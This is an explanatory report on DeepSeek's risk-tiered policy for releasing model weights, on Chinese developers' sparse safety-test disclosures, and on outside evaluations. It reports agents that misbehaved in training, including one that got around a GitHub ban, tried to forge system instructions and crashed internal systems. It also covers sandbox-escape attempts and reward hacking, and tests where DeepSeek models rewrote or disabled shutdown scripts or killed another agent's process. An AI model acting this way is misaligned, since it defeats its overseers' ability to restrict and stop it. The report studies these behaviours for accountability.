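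| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis | No release unless DeepSeek has documented a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek sets the level separately for each risk area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out. A model with ordinary overall benchmark results could therefore still reach L3 for cyberattacks.

Red-line analysis estimates a model's safety margin, which is the distance between its remaining risk after safeguards and a level that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek says it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

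DeepSeek also writes a risk estimate that records how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how uncertain the estimate is and why. The estimate includes the release's marginal contribution, which is the extra risk it creates given what people can already use, and its cumulative contribution, which is how it adds to a growing total risk. That total might rise substantially even if each release adds little.

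The ethics committee supervises the whole process and must explicitly approve an L2 release. It has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations.

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with that release. It could delay the model, substitute another version or limit some of its capabilities, according to Inc. Russia (2026), a Russian business site. It may still be able to offer the model on its website. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) says that approval for the website or API does not automatically allow DeepSeek to publish the weights. DeepSeek has not named any model it intends to keep closed.

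The policy also has consequences for what outsiders will see. DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose model, covering:

- the model's version, design, size, licence and distribution channels
- its intended uses and known limitations
- its training data, including the treatment of personal information
- confirmation that DeepSeek assessed it under the policy, and for which risks
- a summary of test results, including outside tests, with the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision

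The last item is the most useful for judging the policy, because a reader could compare DeepSeek's reasons with the test results and see whether they support the release. The first model card after 3 December 2026 will be an early check on whether DeepSeek follows its procedure.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and wants to release its weights. The invented scores below represent the model's dangerous abilities in each area, with a higher score meaning more danger. A real assessment would combine many tests and much judgement.

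| Risk area | DeepSeek's model | Best open-weight model | Frontier | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 62 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 64 | 55 | 75 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 70 | 78 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 40 | 60 | L1 |

The model outperforms the frontier at cyberattacks, so DeepSeek cannot release the weights unless it documents a safety margin for that area. Because of the model's chemical and biological score, DeepSeek must also complete a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, test the model without external guardrails and get the committee's approval. The weights contain all of the model's capabilities, so DeepSeek has to meet the conditions for every area before it releases them.

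Suppose DeepSeek's experts put the red line for cyberattacks at 85 on the same invented scale, three points above the model's score. DeepSeek has published no minimum margin, so its own staff would have to decide whether three points is enough.

If they decide it isn't, DeepSeek could offer the model on its website with strong filters, provided the separate assessment for the website allows it. Or it could train a version that is worse at hacking. If that version scored 58 for cyberattacks, it would be at L1 in that area, but DeepSeek would still have to meet the L2 conditions for chemical and biological risk.

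Now suppose that DeepSeek delays the original model and a rival releases a stronger open-weight model. The frontier stays where it was.

| Risk area | DeepSeek's model | Best open-weight model, before and after | Frontier | Level, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 62, then 76 | 80 | L3, still L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 64 | 55, then 68 | 75 | L2, then L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 70, then 71 | 78 | L1, still L1 |
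| Loss of control | 35 | 40, then 42 | 60 | L1, still L1 |

DeepSeek's model is as good at biology as before, but the rival's model is now better, so the L2 conditions for chemical and biological risk no longer apply.

The cyberattack level could also fall. If an American company launched a closed model that scored 90, the frontier would move up and DeepSeek's model would drop to L2. If someone then released an open-weight model that scored 84, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1. DeepSeek could then publish the weights without a red-line analysis, even though its model would still be only three points below the invented red line.

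### Relative and absolute thresholds

DeepSeek's levels are relative thresholds because they depend on other companies' models. A red line is closer to an absolute threshold, since a dangerous ability remains dangerous even if other models have it. DeepSeek uses both, but under its levels, how a model compares with other companies' models determines whether DeepSeek has to check it against the absolute threshold.

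A good argument for starting with the comparison is that withholding a model does little to stop a criminal who can already download another that is equally good at hacking. It also deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool. Tse and colleagues likewise say that a model adds minimal risk if it offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

The comparison is also easier to carry out, because DeepSeek can run the same tests on two models and see which does better. To set an absolute threshold, it would need to know what score corresponds to a real attack or a real pathogen, and the Shanghai results show how uncertain that is for biology. A relative threshold at least lets a company start making decisions while researchers work on better tests.

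But the market can move quickly. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 roughly matched American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to a joint American and British evaluation reported by Lawfare. If DeepSeek's policy had existed then, Moonshot's decision to release K3 could have given DeepSeek more freedom by raising the L1 limit in any area where K3 outperformed earlier open models.

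The UK AI Security Institute found that the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). This would narrow L2, DeepSeek's middle level, which covers only models between the best open-weight model and the frontier. If the gap closed, L2 would disappear, and a small difference in a test score could separate a model that DeepSeek may release freely from one that it must normally withhold. The institute also found a larger gap on some tests than on its narrow cyber tasks, so DeepSeek's choice of tests could affect which level a model is assigned.

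The marginal-risk argument has weaknesses too, because it lets the least cautious developer set the limit on acceptable risk for everyone else. If a company with no safety procedure releases a dangerous model, DeepSeek can place its own equally dangerous model at L1. The limit is also unlikely to come down, because nobody can recall the first model.

Models with the same test scores can pose different risks. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which keeps some attackers out. Many more people could use a smaller DeepSeek model with the same hacking score, so its marginal risk would be considerable even though comparing capabilities would suggest L1.

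DeepSeek's best reply is that it also records how much each release adds to cumulative risk. Tse and colleagues explain that small increases in risk can add up even if every release looks acceptable by itself, and they recommend that developers periodically check whether the total calls for a different threshold. But recording the total does not limit it, so DeepSeek would also need to say how large a total would make it reject an otherwise acceptable release.

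The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a US think tank, argues for assessing Chinese AI in absolute terms. Its report is about risks to the United States, but the reasoning applies here too. What a model can do matters as well as how far it is behind its competitors, because a model that helps a terrorist is still harmful even if a better one exists.

The relative levels are a sensible way to decide how much testing a model needs, but they should not exempt a model that is already close to the red line from red-line analysis. DeepSeek's general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable remaining risk could still stop an L1 release, if the company's risk estimate were thorough enough to find the problem. Requiring red-line analysis for every model above a fixed level of capability would be safer, because a rival's release could not remove the requirement.

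### Where DeepSeek's procedure could fail

The safety margin is the most important condition for an L3 model, but DeepSeek documents it internally and has published no minimum. Two careful experts could disagree about whether the same results show a sufficient margin. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had applied the same standard to two successive models, or had accepted a smaller margin because a competitor was about to launch. Cheng also says the industry has not yet solved the problem of measuring the margin.

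DeepSeek has some reason for secrecy, because an attacker might learn from a detailed biological threshold which abilities to look for. But the company could publish a range, or let an outside expert confirm that it had used the same margin each time. The reasons it has promised to give in its model cards could also help if they are specific.

The committee's independence is also a problem. Its members include people from the product and operations teams, who may want the model to launch on time. The committee needs people who can explain how customers will use a model and what the filters can do, but these members are employees judging their own company's product. Liang Wenfeng's majority stake would also make it hard for the committee to stop a release that he strongly wanted. Outside experts can attend by invitation, but an outsider with a vote and the right to publish objections would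 be a stronger check.

The test without external guardrails may also miss the worst case, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. Tse and colleagues therefore say that worst-case tests, in which testers retrain the model as an attacker would, are necessary before open release. If DeepSeek switched off only the filters, a model could pass because it had learned to refuse dangerous requests, then stop refusing them after a day of further training.

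A company cannot undo the release of a model's weights. DeepSeek plans to monitor public reports about its released models and to accept reports of problems, but it cannot repair every copy. Under the Shanghai approach, if a model is found to belong in the red zone after release, only wider measures remain, such as stronger defences elsewhere. This is a reason to stage a release, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, which it gave to vetted security partners before publishing the weights. If the partners find a serious flaw in the first stage, the company can still withhold the weights.

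The levels also apply to a model's release through the two named channels, so a model that DeepSeek used only internally would seem to fall outside them. Such a model could still attack other systems or help to train a more capable successor. DeepSeek does promise to protect its models against theft and unauthorised release. The levels depend on this protection, because a thief could publish the weights without going through the committee.

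### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have disclosed

Before DeepSeek published its policy, several competitors had taken a more direct step against misuse. Alibaba and Tencent had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of advanced models, and in October 2026 Concordia AI summarised a similar development at Moonshot as "Kimi curbs cyber offense". These measures could do more to prevent an attack than a well-written policy that a company ignores.

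How much they help depends on the method. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues describe this as one of the most durable defences, although a user can still give the model dangerous information later. A developer can also try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model after training, but this is much weaker. Researchers have broken leading methods of this kind by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

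Cyber capabilities are especially hard to target, because a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program can often exploit it too. If a company removed all the knowledge useful for attacks, its model would probably become worse at defending computers. Outsiders would therefore need test results for both attack and defence, preferably from before and after retraining.

A safety measure also differs from a framework. The company may have chosen it for one model and may drop it for the next. To count as a framework, a document should at least say which dangers the company tests for, what result would trigger action and how that result affects release. By this standard, the disclosures look like this:

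| Organisation | What it has disclosed | Threshold linked to release? | A framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | General procedure for developers | Yes, red and yellow lines | Yes, for others to adopt |
| DeepSeek | Policy for its own models | Yes, L1 to L3, with internal red lines | Yes |
| Alibaba | Reduced cyber capabilities | None known | No |
| Tencent | Reduced cyber capabilities | None known | No |
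| Moonshot | Curbs on cyber offence | None known | No |

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot may have internal procedures that they have not published, but nobody outside can check a release against them. On 4 December 2026, for example, TechNode reported that Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B. A careful framework might well have allowed the release of this fairly small model with few conditions. However, Alibaba has published no threshold that would let a reader confirm this or see at what point a larger Qwen model would need stricter treatment.

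## What the companies publish about their own safety tests

Chinese developers often say that they test their models for safety, but they rarely publish the results. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading developers and found a published safety test result for 31 of them. The developer had published the result by launch day for only nine of those releases.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, in a public document about its models and training, says it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and is developing internal systems for managing risk. This general claim may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without a named model, a test and a finding. To look for these, a reader can pick one model and search its model card, launch notes and technical report, as SemiAnalysis did on a large scale.

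### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. For each release, the researchers recorded the date, the licence and whether people could download the weights, then searched the documents that came with it.

A release counted only if there was a published figure or substantive conclusion about that particular model. According to The Indian Express, the subjects that qualified were harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. A statement that the developer had "safety-trained" or evaluated the model did not qualify.

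| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Result tied to a named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| of which at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| of which after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| of which timing unexplained | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| In neither group | 13 | 1.5% |

The figure for results after launch comes from the Russian security news site SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), which gives a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The six releases with unexplained timing and the 13 in neither group were calculated by subtraction, and press accounts of the count do not explain them. The 13 may be releases with only a general safety statement, which SemiAnalysis would not have counted as a result, but this is a guess. Even if all 13 had published proper results, the share would rise only from 3.6 to 5.1 per cent.

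The few results published by launch were also narrow. Of the nine sets, four covered behavioural safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, and three covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. SecurityLab says the tests of GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those capabilities. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

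### How much the 3.6 per cent shows

The percentage is low partly because SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's result to that model's other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in six sizes and published a thorough test of only the largest, the count would show one disclosure in six, although readers would have learned something about the whole family. The strict rule is reasonable because a smaller or later version can behave differently, but it tends to lower the percentage for companies that release many variants. SemiAnalysis warns against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name their versions and sizes differently.

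The total also includes research models and models from as early as 2021, which few people would expect to come with a bioweapons test. Removing the research models would raise the share to only 4.2 per cent, even if all 31 results belonged to product models.

A better figure would cover only each company's flagship text models. SemiAnalysis' published totals do not separate these, but they limit the number of flagship results to at most 31. The table below assumes that all 31 results belonged to flagships, the most favourable case for the companies, and tries three invented totals for the number of flagships.

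| Flagships per company, 2021 to 2026 | Total | Highest possible share with any result | Highest possible share with a result by launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 69% | 20% |
| 10 | 90 | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 180 | 17% | 5% |

So the headline figure could greatly understate how often companies eventually publish something about the safety of their most important models. But even if each company had released only five flagships in almost six years, four in five would have had no published safety test result at launch.

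SecurityLab also reports that 93 per cent of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had no published result. These models include many of the most capable systems, and they are too recent for age to explain the missing results, although small variants might explain some of them. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading developers had published safety results with at least one release in the past year. This is consistent with SecurityLab's count, because a company can publish results for one release and none for most of the others.

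SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published system cards or safety reports for some major launches, but those launches are not comparable with a Chinese total that includes every small variant. A count of all American releases by the same rules would probably also find many without results. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which ranked the same three companies highest overall and OpenAI first in risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations. That supports the view that the leading American companies disclose more, but doesn't measure the difference.

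Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. The South China Morning Post, for example, reported that DeepSeek had privately tested for severe risks in 2025. According to ChinAI, CAICT tested 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in July 2025 but anonymised most of the results it reported. A buyer often could not tell from them whether a particular Qwen model had passed.

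A company that doesn't publish a test score isn't always hiding a bad result, either. Zhipu reported no scores for GLM-5.2 on agent security benchmarks, which test whether an attacker can take over an agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, then found that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack the model, so Zhipu had apparently left out a strength it could have publicised.

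For these reasons, the count does not support SecurityLab's headline that China threw out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. It also does not show that companies broke their pledges. Seven of the nine companies, counting ByteDance through Volcano Engine, promised to red-team before each release when they signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. But the commitments date from December 2024, after many of the releases, and do not require companies to publish the results. A signatory could have tested every model since then and still have almost all its releases among the 813.

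The count does show that the companies give little evidence to anyone who has to decide whether to trust a particular model on the day it comes out.

### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

DeepSeek's record shows how disclosure can change from one model to the next, and it has not simply improved with time.

In September 2025, about eight months after releasing R1's weights, DeepSeek published a paper on the model in *Nature* that included a section on safety. Despite the delay, this was more safety information than most Chinese releases had. The paper was also peer-reviewed, and referees can ask for evidence that a company might otherwise leave out.

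Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the China Media Project, found that DeepSeek's own technical papers show jailbreaks succeeding up to three times as often against its model as against equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. That is the worst comparison, and it does not show whether the underlying rate was low or high. Still, DeepSeek's willingness to publish a figure that outsiders can use against it makes the rest of its account more believable.

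DeepSeek says a "risk control system" solves the problem. Lingua Sinica doubts this because its staff could still jailbreak the model on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running. The downloadable weights don't include the system, so the figure measured without it applies to them.

In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, another open-weight model, which it described as competitive with the best American models though slightly behind them. This time the system card did not mention safety tests. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim wrote that the company did not appear to have done any before release, and that if it had skipped them it was being extremely irresponsible. He conceded that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them.

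Hashim also thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But he argued that some future model will be, and that a developer can find out which one only by testing each model before publishing its weights. This is a strong argument for testing, but DeepSeek may have tested V3.2, since it had reportedly been running private evaluations only a few months earlier. Hashim also thought the uncertainty hurts DeepSeek even if it does test. If outsiders can't tell whether a Chinese company tests its models, American companies have an excuse to cut corners themselves, and American politicians have another argument for restricting chip exports.

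In 2026, the year of the V4 models, DeepSeek became more open about how its agents misbehave during training. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, surveyed that year's technical papers from Chinese developers and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. One recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

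| Date | Document | What a reader learns about safety |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *Nature* paper on R1 | Has a safety section, eight months after release |
| December 2025 | System card for V3.2 | Nothing about safety tests |
| 2026 | Technical papers | Specific accounts of agents misbehaving in training |
| December 2026 | Risk policy | A promise to summarise test results in future model cards |

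The 2026 accounts are valuable, but they do not replace safety tests. An anecdote from training shows that a model did something at least once, but not how often the released version would do it or whether later training fixed the problem. The accounts also contain nothing about pathogens. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had published tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks for a frontier text model, and this finding covers the V4 models released by mid-September.

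### What agents did during training

Most of the misbehaviour in these papers is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to get a high score without doing the task its designers intended. In a well-known case from 2016, an OpenAI agent learning a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

A coding agent can do something similar. Developers often train and test these agents on real bugs from public software projects, so the fix may already be on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. An agent with access to GitHub may copy the fix, and the scoring program will count it as a success.

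Colville found several Chinese companies describing behaviour of this kind:

| Developer | What it reported |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An agent reached GitHub by other channels after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Zhipu | Agents used network access available in their sandboxes to look for answers outside the test |
| Xiaomi | The same |
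| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively" |
| MiniMax | Reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in training realistic chatbots; nothing about sandboxes |

DeepSeek's case is the most serious of these. The company had denied its agent access to GitHub, and the agent found another way to reach it, whereas an agent that uses an open connection to find an answer may be doing something nobody told it to avoid. Forging system instructions is worse still, because developers use these to tell a model what it may do.

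Alibaba has tested for this behaviour more systematically. In late September, its AI division published a comparison of Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to find answers, though Qwen3.8 tried too. Alibaba competes with Zhipu, so this result needs independent confirmation. The comparison also did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, which matters a great deal for judging the danger.

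Alibaba's Qwen team had already argued in June that developers cannot simply patch reward hacking, calling it "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". On this view, a developer that reports no reward hacking has probably not looked hard enough or has decided not to publish what it found. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they admit is therefore risky. DeepSeek looks worst in the table above largely because it wrote the most, while MiniMax, which Colville considers the most opaque, looks fairly harmless.

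None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly configured sandbox or causing a security incident at another organisation, and Colville knows of no outside evaluator who has produced evidence of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted to incidents at other organisations. Chinese developers' apparently better record may partly reflect less capable models. According to The Korea Times, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has publicly wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies are debating. There may also have been incidents that nobody has published.

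### Telling the authorities and telling the public

China's 2025 cybersecurity incident rules set a four-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the authorities but do not require companies to tell the public.

The rules are also about cybersecurity incidents in general, so they fit some kinds of AI misbehaviour better than others. A company would probably have to report its agent breaking into a hospital's server, but the rules might not apply if the agent cheated on a test inside the company's own network and engineers stopped it. Such cheating could still be an early warning of a break-in. Whether a company had to report crashes like those DeepSeek and Moonshot described would presumably depend on how much damage they did.

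In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised China's binding rules on incident reporting and content labels for giving Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The praise is fair when it comes to accountability to the state, because a Chinese regulator may learn of an incident quickly and can order the company to act. But the rules would not warn a foreign hospital running the same open-weight model.

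American federal law has no comprehensive public-disclosure requirement either, as Colville points out. OpenAI and Anthropic described their incidents largely by choice. But Hugging Face told the public about the attack on it before OpenAI gave its own account. Victims that can speak freely are a useful check because they can disclose an incident even when the developer would rather wait.

Colville thinks this check is less reliable in China, because both the developer and the victim would report to the authorities and neither would have to publish anything. He also notes a long decline in public information about emergencies under Xi Jinping. Zhipu's withdrawn list of software vulnerabilities suggests that officials can affect voluntary disclosure too. Many Chinese developers have no published policy to protect whistleblowers, which removes another way for incidents to become public. The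 lack of a reported Chinese equivalent to the Hugging Face attack is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Reading a Chinese model card

The value of a published safety result depends on five details. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash by the Beijing group Fangcun AI. The test is a useful example because it includes nearly all five details.

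1. **Which version did they test?** Look for the full name, including any date or size. Fangcun names V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. A result for that version may not hold for the next one, or for a smaller model with a similar name. Fangcun's testing ran from 4 to 25 October, so the earliest runs were presumably on the older V4 systems that it used for comparison.

2. **Which risks did the tests cover?** A high score for refusing offensive requests says nothing about whether the model can help with a cyberattack. Write down each danger with its own result, and leave a blank where there is none. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of whether an agent would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. Someone worried about biological weapons would have to look elsewhere.

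3. **Were the filters on?** Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API, so its results describe the hosted model. For downloadable weights, look for a test without the company's filters, as DeepSeek's new policy requires. If a card doesn't say, assume that the result applies only to the company's own service.

4. **Did the results appear before or after launch?** Compare the date of the safety document with the release date, and check whether the developer added the safety section to an existing page later. A delay of 42 days, the median in SemiAnalysis' count, matters most for open weights, which the developer cannot recall.

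5. **Who did the testing, and on what terms?** A developer knows its own model best but has an interest in a good result. An outside group may depend on the developer for money or access. Fangcun says it took no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. That makes its findings more independent, but it also means that Fangcun could not examine the model before the public did.

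## What outside testers have found

Two Beijing groups tested DeepSeek's models and reported in autumn 2026 that the newer ones are safer than the older ones. Both groups also found that a model disabled its shutdown mechanism in about 40 per cent of certain tests. DeepSeek paid one group and gave the other neither money nor special access, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

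A developer can give hired testers access that other outsiders lack, but those testers may hope to be hired again. Unpaid groups have no client to please, though they can usually examine only what any customer can buy. Government bodies have more money and authority than either kind of tester, and they also have national interests to defend.

| Tester | Relation to the developer | What it tested | Results |
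|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Commissioned and paid by DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Published |
| Fangcun AI and another firm | Worked with Tencent before release | Tencent's Hy4 | None known |
| Fangcun AI | No money or special access from DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Published |
| CAICT | Chinese state institute; companies register | Models and agents from several companies | Mostly anonymised |
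| CAISI | US government body | Several DeepSeek models | Published |

### Concordia AI's paid test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the August version of the model. It appeared in late November, after people had been using that version for about three months. Concordia AI compared the August version with the April version and with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

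The testers worked through an API and did not examine the model's internals. They used standard benchmarks and red-teaming, and tested the model with and without additional guardrails. They also looked for benchmark questions that might have leaked into the training data, since a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is. They read the logs for anything that could distort a score. For example, a careless tester might mistake a refusal in a capability test for not knowing the answer.

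| Risk area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help users find and exploit software flaws; cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may make some dual-use laboratory knowledge easier to get |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but was not the strongest model tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but clearly less often than other models |
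| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long; sometimes rewrites shutdown scripts |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and best closed models. Under the policy DeepSeek published about a week later, this would apparently put the model at L1, the level with the fewest conditions on releasing weights.

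But Concordia AI warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". Attempts to get round the safeguards lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. A more capable model could therefore be safer in practice if it is harder to misuse.

The results on shutdown scripts, short programs that stop the model, attracted the most attention. In tests without guardrails, the model rewrote these scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases, which would have kept it running. With guardrails, it did so in 12 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is more relevant to a company that downloads V4 Pro and adds no guardrails of its own.

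The model also showed some tendency to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the task. DeepSeek and other developers had described similar behaviour in training.

The August version was still much safer than the April one. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test.

### What DeepSeek's money could and could not buy

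According to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026), Concordia AI told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had agreed not to review, change or block the findings. The two sides also fixed the fee in advance, whatever the results. These terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence a report, and the unflattering shutdown figures suggest that they worked.

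DeepSeek still decided whether to commission a test. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to commission one, so commissioned reports may make the industry look better than it is, even if every tester is honest.

Concordia AI also has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. It has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, according to the Vietnamese report *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, from Báo Mới. It wrote its guidance on open-weight models with staff of Zhipu, whose model was one of the rivals in the comparison. This doesn't show that Concordia AI adjusted its findings. But a tester in its position could more easily soften a general judgement than a figure, so the 40 per cent figure deserves more trust than the statement that safety had improved "substantially".

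The test also had a technical limit, because testing a model through an API, even without guardrails, does not show how the model would behave after someone retrained it.

### Tencent's reviews of Hy4

In early November 2026, Tencent had two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, assess the risks of Hy4 before it released the model's weights, Báo Mới reports. Alice is an AI safety start-up with Israeli and American roots.

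Tencent timed its review better than DeepSeek did. If the reviewing firms had found that Hy4 gave real help with a cyberattack, Tencent could have retrained the model or withheld its weights. DeepSeek could use Concordia AI's results only for later versions, because it could no longer recall copies of the August version.

Reports of the Tencent reviews include no findings, and Tencent has not published a framework specifying which results would delay a release. The firms may have found nothing serious, Tencent may have fixed what they found, or it may have released Hy4 despite their concerns. Until one of the three publishes something, the reviews are very little evidence that Hy4 is safe, though they do suggest that Tencent was willing to let outsiders look.

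### Fangcun AI's unpaid test of V4.1 Flash

In October, Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API. DeepSeek was not paying Fangcun for the test, so it could not withhold payment.

The model Fangcun picked was also widely used. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, the units of text a model reads and generates, according to Fangcun's figures in a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

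The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several of the 34 evaluations, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools, and tests that explicitly instructed it to allow a shutdown.

After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests in which it had not been told to allow the shutdown. When the testers explicitly told it to do so, the figure was 2 per cent.

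In a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that agent. In one respect this is more worrying than the 39 per cent, because the model broke a clear rule. But a single incident cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Fangcun was independent in this test, but a few weeks later it was reviewing Hy4 with Tencent, so a future Fangcun report on a Tencent model would need more scrutiny.

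Stan reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, also found the built-in protections of DeepSeek's V4 Pro brittle across high-risk areas.

### The drop from 39 to 2 per cent

The drop from 39 to 2 per cent after one instruction is evidence against the model having something like an instinct for self-preservation, because a strong and settled tendency to avoid shutdown should not almost disappear so easily. A simpler explanation is that the model had a task to finish, the shutdown would have prevented it, and nobody had said which took priority. According to Reuters, Fangcun's researchers offer a similar explanation, writing that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

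This is fairly good news for a business that uses the model, since it can add the instruction at no cost, but it has to know that the instruction is necessary. A company that shuts down 1,000 agents under conditions like those in the test should expect about 390 to disable the shutdown software if it has not added the instruction, and about 20 if it has. Twenty would be far too many if the agents controlled payments or machinery, so such a company would also need a way to stop them from a system they cannot reach.

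The 2 per cent figure also comes from a simple situation in which the model had a clear instruction. A real agent may get conflicting orders. For example, its owner might tell it to finish a job whatever happens, while an attacker hides another instruction in an email. The figure does not show what the model would do then, and it may not hold for a version that someone has retrained.

It would be easy to read Fangcun's results as a repeat of Concordia AI's, because the higher figures are almost the same:

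| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro 0813 | V4.1 Flash-1017 |
| Higher rate | 40%, without guardrails | 39%, after a shutdown warning |
| Lower rate | 12%, with guardrails | 2%, when told to allow shutdown |
| What the testers changed | Protection outside the model | The instruction to the model |

The groups used different models and different tests, so the similarity between 39 and 40 per cent may be a coincidence. Together, their results show that two recent DeepSeek models sometimes interfere with a shutdown. Fangcun got its 39 per cent through the public API, with whatever protections DeepSeek had running there, so users of the hosted service can't assume that DeepSeek's guardrails will prevent this behaviour.

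A useful next experiment would test one model with neither guardrails nor the instruction, with each alone, and with both. This would show how much each measure contributes and whether the two together bring the rate close to zero.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

A report on one version of a model goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek had already released V4.1 Flash by the time Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro. Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which regularly tests models from Chinese and foreign developers to track changes over time.

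The platform gives models a "Risk Index" in each of four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of the platform's first report, shows that in the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index any model had reached rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyber offence and 17 per cent for chemical risks.

These are increases in a running maximum, which can never fall. If one developer released an unusually risky model, the maximum would rise even if all the others made theirs safer. The figures therefore describe the riskiest models and show little about typical ones. This matters for Chinese developers because the cyber risk of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then declined.

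OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low on the index in all four areas, although they were among the most capable models at the time. The index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability. A high score could therefore mean that a model is exceptionally capable, or only moderately capable but poorly protected, and a developer would need to fix different things in each case.

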